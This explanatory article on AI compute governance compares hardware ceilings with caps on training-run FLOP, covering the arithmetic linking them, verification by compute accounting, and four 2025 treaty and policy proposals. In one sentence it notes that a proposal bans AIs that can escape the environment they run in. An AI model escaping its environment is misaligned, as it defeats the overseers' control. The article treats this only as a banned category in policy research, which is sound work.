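# Combining ceilings on AI hardware with caps on individual training runs

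## What do a hardware ceiling and a training-run cap each limit?

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2023, researchers and some governments have considered restraining the most advanced AI by limiting the compute behind it. A hardware ceiling limits how many specialised AI chips a state, company or site may have. A training-run cap, or run cap, limits how much calculation a developer may use to train one AI model. Rules that include both form a layered design.

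Inspectors can count chips, but they learn little from the count about what the chips are doing. A cap on training runs comes closer to the actual worry, the creation of a dangerous model, though enforcing it requires finding out what the chips computed. The appeal of combining the two is clear, but it is much less clear whether two limits would prevent more violations than one or mainly add complexity. That depends partly on how companies build and run AI models.

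### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all have their own chips, so analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, multiples of the speed of one Nvidia H100. In Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Owners*, one Google TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

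Gaming computers also contain fast processors, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes these from AI chips by their weaker interconnect. Interconnect is the set of high-speed links that let many chips work on one training run. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them across many chips. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and the chips normally have to pass results to one another at every step. A group of chips wired together for this work is called a cluster, and one data centre may house several. Researchers are also developing low-communication training methods, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely, so slower links suffice.

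In pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model with smaller amounts of chosen material and with practice on tasks. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days to months, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes, while the load from inference varies more. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few.

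### Quantity and speed

FLOP counts floating-point operations, which are individual multiplications and additions, and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The size of a run is like the amount of water in a bath, and the speed is like the flow from a hose. A hose that delivers 15 litres a minute fills a 150-litre bath in ten minutes, and a second hose halves the time but doesn't change the amount of water. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends that lawmakers write FLOP when they mean the quantity, to avoid confusion with FLOP/s.

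An H100 runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Its rated speed doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers, to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a rule written in FLOP/s has to specify the number format.

Shavit calculated what such speeds mean for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training took 3.14×10^23 FLOP, which about 3,640 H100s could do in a day, or ten H100s in a year, if no chip ever idled. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time. The largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At the rated speed, 100,000 H100s could do that in about two months.

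A hardware ceiling limits the rate of computation, while a training-run cap limits the total computation used in a run. A ceiling alone therefore makes a run slower but not impossible.

### What each limit counts

Hardware limits come in three forms, and each leaves something different free.

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ceiling | All AI chips that a state, company or coalition holds | What the holder does with them |
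| Cluster ceiling | AI chips connected or housed together, either outright or without monitoring | The number of separate clusters |
| Production limit | New chips leaving the factories | Every chip already sold |
| Run cap | Total FLOP that goes into training one model | The number of models, and all inference |

"Holds" in the first row could mean owns or uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. A ceiling on ownership would therefore restrict the cloud companies, while one on use would restrict the developers themselves but require an overseer to track rental contracts as well as chips.

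A ceiling on cluster size can still allow larger clusters under monitoring. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) allows clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but only in declared data centres where inspectors or instruments check what the chips do.

A production limit can slow or stop growth in the stock of AI chips, but it doesn't affect the chips that already exist. That stock is already large. It had passed 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Epoch AI's later figures put its growth at about 2.6-fold a year. Production caps are also proposed less often than training-run caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which include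 production caps.

The run cap has its own loose end, which is whether post-training counts towards the total. Some proposals give it a separate limit.

### What an overseer can observe

New chips are the easiest thing to monitor because so few firms can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

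Chips already sold are harder to count, though it is still possible in principle. Epoch AI estimates that five American technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten used data covering 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips is enough for a stock ceiling, but inspectors need to know where the chips are. For a cluster ceiling, they also need to know which chips a site has linked together. Shavit left open how to confirm a data centre's past wiring.

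A training run is a temporary process on chips that leaves behind a file of weights. Barnett notes that for the largest openly published models this file is around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. An overseer therefore has to infer the run from records, instruments or inspection.

One can calculate a run's FLOP from records of the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of how many chips were used and for how long. Heim counts it as an advantage that developers plan large runs carefully and so know the figure before they start. Instruments can be used to check the records. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, told training apart from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using only a chip's power draw. However, they measured a single chip in a test set-up, not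 a data centre.

The method that ties these together is compute accounting. Owners declare what their chips did, and the overseer checks that the declarations are true and that no large block of chip time is missing from them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose to account for chips because the alternatives are worse: electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. They split the work into four checks:

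- that declared uses really happened as described;
- that those uses obey the rules;
- that declared data centres do nothing large on the side;
- that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest check. The fourth check concerns hardware, even when the rule limits training runs.

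### Why neither limit looks sufficient alone

Chips permitted for inference under a hardware ceiling can also be used for training. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and training, according to Epoch AI. The inference half comes to some 870,000 H100-equivalents, which in theory could do all the arithmetic of the Grok 4 training run in a week. That is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a real run would take longer because it wastes capacity and the chips are not all on one fast network. To stretch a run of that size beyond a year, a ceiling would have to be somewhere in the tens of thousands of chips, a few per cent of what OpenAI uses to serve its customers. A government willing to accept so little inference capacity could rely on hardware limits alone. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of superintelligence,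 considered decommissioning existing chips and their supply chain, and estimated that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to cheat. They still chose to keep the chips and monitor their use, so that people could continue using existing models.

A run cap has the opposite defect, because nobody can check it on chips that nobody has located. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need physical access and that remote checks don't remove this need, since an owner in an unknown place can decline to install the monitoring firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore put locating chips before checking what known chips do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, treats secret data centres as a separate problem from chip-use checks, which cover only declared hardware.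 Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new, trackable ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. For a cap on single runs, that seems right. But the argument assumes a determined cheat. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that is useful as long as companies report honestly. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that will accept much lower assurance. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and their designs assume hostile states with large budgets. A reader who expects milder opponents should be less pessimistic than they are about a run cap alone.

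### Origins in 2023

Two proposals from 2023 shaped the later debate. One, by Shavit, was a technical plan for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save traces of the training the chip took part in, owners would keep records that inspectors could match against those traces, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a hidden supply. Checking a run therefore required keeping track of the hardware. Shavit also recognised that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find. Those chips limited how small a run the system could reliably detect.

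In November of that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty for a global compute cap. It would have prohibited AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulated those above 10^21. The upper limit was strict even then, since PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had used about 2.6×10^24 FLOP in training. The draft defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, which on a literal reading excludes the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use for training. States would also have reported the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, under a procedure that had to make it possible to check declared facilities thoroughly and detect secret ones.

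Neither Shavit's paper nor the treaty set a maximum for the chips themselves. Both aimed to establish where the hardware was so that a rule about training runs could be enforced. Later proposals set a numerical limit on the hardware too.

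## Which proposals combine the two limits, and at what levels?

Four proposals from 2025 pair a limit on training runs with some limit on hardware. Their bans on training start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The hardware limits also differ in kind. One caps the number of chips in a building, and another caps the speed at which anyone may run a single model.

### A low training limit and 16 unmonitored chips

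The strictest of the four is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

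Under the draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and need no approval below that. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they can try to stop large modifications. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

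The draft also closes the number-format gap in the 2023 treaty by having developers count either the operations they ran or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

In a post about the thresholds, MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake early. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much compute. MIRI expected an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. Because the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a better model than it did in 2025. Existing law is much more permissive. California's extra duties start at 10^26 FLOP, and MIRI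 would forbid some models too small to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Under the ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters, chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Nvidia sells H100s in eight-chip servers, so an owner could keep two servers in an unmonitored building but not three. New chips would be tracked from the factory until they are installed in a monitored facility.

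The 16-chip limit is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored hardware impractically slow: a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years. A monitored site with 100,000 chips could stay in place under private ownership. Enforcing the training limit there depends on inspectors being able to tell what the chips are doing, and if they can't, the owner must switch the chips off. The proposal therefore relies mainly on monitoring and uses the 16-chip limit to keep unmonitored clusters small.

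Scher and colleagues didn't think the two limits would be enough alone. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists distributed training and better AI chips among the other restricted subjects. These research restrictions are probably the most controversial part of the plan, and the numerical limits would not work for long without them.

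### Higher training limits and a speed limit on models

Two of the other proposals would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated size of the Grok 4 run. Every model publicly known by mid-2026 would have been legal under that ban.

Andrea Miotti, co-author of the 2023 treaty, wrote one of them, *A Narrow Path*, with colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan bans some kinds of system whatever their size, including AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can escape the environment they run in. Much of the rest requires a licence. A ControlAI brief describes three tiers, starting with a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP, which requires the developer to submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Koopmanschap and Barten add that changes that make an existing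 model more capable also need a licence, and that this requirement has no FLOP threshold. The size-based ban starts at a thousand times the level in the 2023 treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list two speed limits for the plan, a ban above 10^19 FLOP/s and a licence requirement above 10^17. Those are the speeds of about 10,000 and 100 H100s. Their table doesn't specify whether the limits apply to a data centre or to one model. If no data centre could exceed 10,000 H100s, the largest sites in the world would have to close or break up, whereas a limit on each model would let them stay open.

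On either reading, the plan depends mostly on the licensing authorities. These national regulators would issue and revoke the licences and could stop a run or close a project. They are meant to be independent of politics, which would be hard to achieve in China, where regulators work within ministries that the Party leads.

The other proposal with a ban at 10^27 FLOP relies less on new institutions. Anthony Aguirre sets it out in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in 2025. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and to manage artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is at once highly capable, autonomous and general. The compute limits are meant to prevent superintelligence. He considers them a blunt tool for managing AGI, where he would rely more on strict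 legal liability and on licences that depend on a system's abilities. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan.

His training limit covers data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the final run, under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training also counts toward the total. Discarded trial models don't count.

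Aguirre's second limit applies to running a model, and caps the computation that goes into its outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. For a model in steady use, this rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the limit comes to about 100,000 H100s. A data centre could be any size if no single model used more than this. It is less clear how the rule would treat a popular chatbot, where thousands of copies of one model answer different people at once.

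The plan's closest equivalent to a cluster ceiling is a lower threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Chips in a high-speed cluster that reaches this threshold would need regular permission to keep running from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them. The cluster would remain legal as long as the permissions continued. The threshold is about 60 times MIRI's and would not affect most university clusters.

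Aguirre's plan enforces its limits mostly through controls built into the chips. He argues that because a handful of companies control the supply of AI chips, governments could verify the limits with those companies' cooperation and without intrusive surveillance. This works for chips whose makers build in the controls and whose owners accept them, but less well for chips already in unknown hands. Koopmanschap and Barten list no measure in his plan for finding hidden facilities.

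### Quotas on chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to halt training above a dangerous scale. Most of its authors are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development.

Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to a ceiling on total holdings. Countries would agree on production quotas for advanced AI chips and divide them among manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. Export authorities would also limit how many chips each buyer could purchase. Neither limit would apply to existing stocks of chips. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of large customers and their purposes for renting chips.

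To limit training, each chip would have a FLOP budget. When the budget ran out, the chip would stop until its owner obtained a new licence from an authority. To impose a pause, the authority would refuse renewals. Further rules would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed.

The proposal combines both kinds of control because each has a known gap. A developer could divide a large run among many chips so that none exceeds its budget, and a limit on cluster size makes that harder. Low-communication training weakens the limit on cluster size, so the proposal would use such limits only alongside something that tracks total compute. It compares its technical, tracking and legal controls to the legs of a tripod, which suggests that they depend on each other rather than serve as backups, since a tripod falls over when it loses one leg.

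Al Ramiah and colleagues are much less definite about levels. They would have an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly, and they suggest lowering the training limit when a new model matches the best earlier one with less compute.

### The limits side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten list the main proposals' thresholds in an appendix. The table below is based on their list, with corrections from the original proposals.

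| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on chips or speed | What the second limit applies to | Limit on total holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; approval above 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips housed or linked together outside monitored facilities | None, but optional limits on yearly production |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; licence above 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence above 10^17 | Unspecified in Koopmanschap and Barten's table | None listed |
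| Keep the Future Human | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; registration above 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; remote permission above 10^18 | The ban to running one model, the permission to a linked cluster | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Example of 10^25 FLOP | Example of 10^20 FLOP/s | A cluster | Purchase limits and production quotas, without figures |

The corrections change how strict some of the plans look. Koopmanschap and Barten class MIRI's 10^22 threshold as monitoring, but the draft requires inspectors to approve the run in writing before it starts, which amounts to a licence. They class Aguirre's 10^25 as a licensing threshold, but in his appendix he asks only that developers register the run, and his scheme doesn't require a licence because of a run's size alone.

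A table in the later paper lists a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues. Their own paper gives that figure, and the 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, as examples from other regulatory proposals of thresholds that bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may well record what he and his colleagues had in mind, but it would be a mistake to treat 10^25 as a worked-out ban.

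Koopmanschap and Barten's table has no figure, for any proposal, for how many chips a state or company may hold in total. Under MIRI's draft, a country could own, say, ten million chips as long as inspectors could monitor them. A country with that many chips might withdraw from the agreement and start a huge training run before anyone could respond. To reduce this risk, MIRI would let the United States and China, as the initial members of the governing council, limit the yearly production of new chips. The detailed designs therefore combine a cap on training runs with a limit on clusters or on speed, while a ceiling on total chip stocks remains mostly an idea.

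### Are 16 chips too few?

MIRI's cluster ceiling has drawn criticism for being too low. When the group announced the draft, one reader pointed out that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would need almost 2,000 years to complete a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known, and that runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. The reader thought a ceiling would be strict enough if an unmonitored cluster needed 50 years to produce a frontier model, even after a tenfold improvement in training methods. That standard would allow about 64 chips.

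The authors replied that the two sides were protecting different training limits. Their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the run in the reader's calculation. They also assume that a violator would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' speed, so 64 H100s would reach the banned level in about six months. The reply is convincing if one accepts their training limit, but it moves the disagreement from the chips to that limit. Someone who would allow models at the 2025 frontier has no reason to accept a ceiling of 16.

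The reader's allowance for better methods also looks small. If methods improve threefold each year, they will use up a factor of ten in about two years. The same trend would weaken MIRI's number, so both sides need restrictions on research to work. Another reader suggested that superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, in which case no cluster ceiling can help, because one H100 can do that much computation in little more than a day.

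Scher and colleagues also accept that the 16-chip ceiling might have to come down to eight. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a version of the treaty with the same 16-chip ceiling, but a footnote there describes 16 chips as twice the number that the book called clearly safe.

A lower ceiling is harder to enforce, and MIRI admits that even 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues expect that finding sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters they would rely on each country's authorities, who can demand declarations, go through sales records and interview technicians. The draft provides for "reasonable efforts" to track sales of individual chips but doesn't require a register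 of all of them.

It also considers bringing chips under monitoring in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then those above 10,000, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then start with the sites they are most likely to find, but states would have more time to hide the rest.

Raising the ceiling to 64 would do little for enforcement, because Scher and colleagues expect that 64 chips would still be difficult to find. It would mainly benefit legitimate users. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab. A lab with somewhat more would have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, since many researchers already rent computing that way.

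## How should the two numbers be set relative to each other?

A hardware ceiling limits how fast someone can compute, and a run cap limits the total computation in a training run, so the two numbers together determine how long a violator who stays under the ceiling would need to exceed the cap. Whether a ceiling of sixteen chips is too high or too low depends on the run cap and on how long a violator is prepared to wait. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to deal with inputs that keep changing and disagreement about what to count in the total.

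### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, Heim and Leonie Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, from the generation before the H100. It runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it would perform about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training and only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

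Dividing the run cap by the permitted speed gives the minimum run time. Sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, and five years at 40 per cent of peak. Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. Two years is the safer figure because an overseer should plan for a competent violator.

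The same ceiling does less to protect the draft's lower limits. Sixteen chips can reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about a week. They can reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks on the same assumptions, or in six months to two years at the efficiency Epoch AI expects of reinforcement learning. The 16-chip ceiling is therefore much better at preventing large new models than at preventing large changes to existing ones.

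In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the banned speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would take about three years to reach the banned training total of 10^27 FLOP. The plan's licensing thresholds are both a hundred times lower, so they give the same time. *Keep the Future Human* pairs 10^27 FLOP with 10^20 FLOP/s, which gives about four months, but that speed limit applies to running a model. The more relevant figure for training is 10^18 FLOP/s, above which a cluster needs regular remote permission. A cluster just below that level would take 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The example figures in the "Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s, give a minimum of only 28 hours.

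Whether two or three years is long enough depends on the violator. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Competitors with newer chips and methods would probably overtake a company that started a three-year run. But a violator would lose much less by being slow under a treaty that froze chips and methods. A patient government might accept two years, and the minimum run time would then be useful mainly because it gives inspectors two years to find the cluster.

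### High caps and low caps

The same equation gives the largest total stock of chips at which a run cap would hold without monitoring. The figures in the table are based on 40 per cent of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

| Run cap | H100-equivalents that would need a year | Time for one million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 3 days |
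| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 4 weeks |
| 10^28 FLOP | 800,000 | 10 months |

A stock ceiling could enforce a cap of 10^28 FLOP more or less on its own. It would allow each company 800,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. For a cap of 10^27, the ceiling falls to 80,000, around 5 per cent of what OpenAI was using. Cutting to that level would be very expensive but is at least imaginable. For a cap of 10^24, a company or country could have only about 80 chips. Nobody could run a large public AI service on that, so a government that wants such a low cap and also wants people to keep using AI has to control what the chips do.

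A low cap also makes hidden chips more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents to be much harder to detect. A hidden site of that size would need eight years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Ordinary cloud customers become relevant too. Epoch AI notes that they can often rent hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months at short notice, and that 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30 per cent of peak would perform around 10^24 FLOP. Someone who needs tens of thousands of chips usually has to buy them, which takes about half a year, and a new data centre typically takes one to two years. With a high cap, a violator who starts without hardware may therefore give the authorities some warning before the run begins.

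### How quickly the numbers go out of date

A ceiling written in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips, because each new chip counts for more, but not for falling prices. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continues, a cluster at MIRI's ceiling, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $150,000 in 2028, and many more people will be able to afford one.

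Lower-precision arithmetic affects the two limits differently. Scher and colleagues rate chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets the same rating at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. But each 8-bit operation counts as a full FLOP towards the run cap. A cluster that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic counts the same towards the ceiling but reaches the run cap in half the time.

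Better training methods matter more than either of these. The treaty draft uses an estimate from 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher:

- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found 16-fold to 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an interval from twofold to 200-fold.
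- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold but a range from twofold to 400-fold, and its authors considered the method quite unreliable.

These differences greatly affect the ceiling. If 16 chips are safe today, the safe number falls to one in two and a half years if the yearly improvement is threefold, in 14 months if it is tenfold, and in 11 months if it is twentyfold.

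The high figures may overstate the problem. They measure how little compute developers need to reproduce an ability that some model already has, and developers catching up can learn from the stronger model's outputs. Reaching an ability that no model has yet is probably harder. Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better data, and that some of the rest appears only in large training runs.

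The most direct evidence for this effect of scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds, a cap that stops developers from training larger models would also slow efficiency gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. As Ho points out, models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

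None of these estimates is reliable enough to write into a treaty, but threefold a year now looks optimistic for an agreement that has to last decades. Someone therefore needs the power to change the limits quickly. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change both the run cap and the cluster ceiling at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The two numbers also have to be changed together. If the technical body cut the run cap to 10^23 FLOP and left the ceiling at 16 chips, the minimum run time would drop from two years to ten weeks.

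### What counts as one run

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14 per cent. Many companies fine-tune the same model, so measuring compute again each time would be a burden with little benefit.

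That advice is now outdated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pre-training to large amounts of reinforcement learning on existing models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base model.

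A cap on pre-training alone would miss a growing part of what makes models capable. Scher and colleagues avoid this by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. Their definitions leave open whether several rounds of post-training on one model count toward a single total, which makes a large difference when the limit on each round is 10^23 FLOP.

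Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to count. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger BERT's abilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. An overseer who counts only the small model's training will record very little compute. Adding the larger model's compute, as Keep the Future Human proposes, gives a more complete total but requires knowing where the training data came from. It could also push a modest model over the cap just because its developer used a frontier model to write some of the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and the reuse of earlier models as ways for capable models to stay below compute thresholds.

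A run cap does not limit computation at inference, when a model can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But reinforcement learning also makes possible tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

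*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, though it acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. The measure might help a regulator judge a finished system, but it is less useful for approving a training run in advance, because users decide later how much inference to pay for.

The hardware ceiling limits inference, since every answer needs chips, and this is an advantage of having both limits. But FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do, because memory and the links between chips also matter. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling fixed in H100-equivalents would therefore have allowed nearly twice as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

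### Is FLOP a good measure of risk?

The argument over thresholds goes back to 2024, when American and European rules had just begun to use them. Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. Regulators can calculate it cheaply, and cloud companies can help check it without seeing the model. With given methods, developers also can't cut compute without getting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that compute predicts how well a model fits its data, fit predicts abilities, and abilities predict risks, each only imperfectly. They concluded that crossing a threshold should lead to reporting and testing, and that the test results should usually decide what happens next.

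In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that fixed thresholds would probably fail even at this. Small models were improving quickly through better data and methods, and no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. She noted that Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many weights. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small model can train on far more data and so use as much compute as a large one. More broadly, she argued that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She preferred a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

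Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's view of the link between compute and ability. GPT-5 is a clear example, as are the estimates of faster progress in training methods. There is also some evidence that her moving threshold would keep regulators' work manageable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

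That kind of threshold would defeat the purpose of a ban, because it would rise whenever someone trained a larger model. The thresholds for filters and bans can need to move in opposite directions. Regulators may want to raise a reporting threshold as experience shows that models just above it are harmless, which Heim and Koessler allow for. The threshold for a ban meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as training methods improve.

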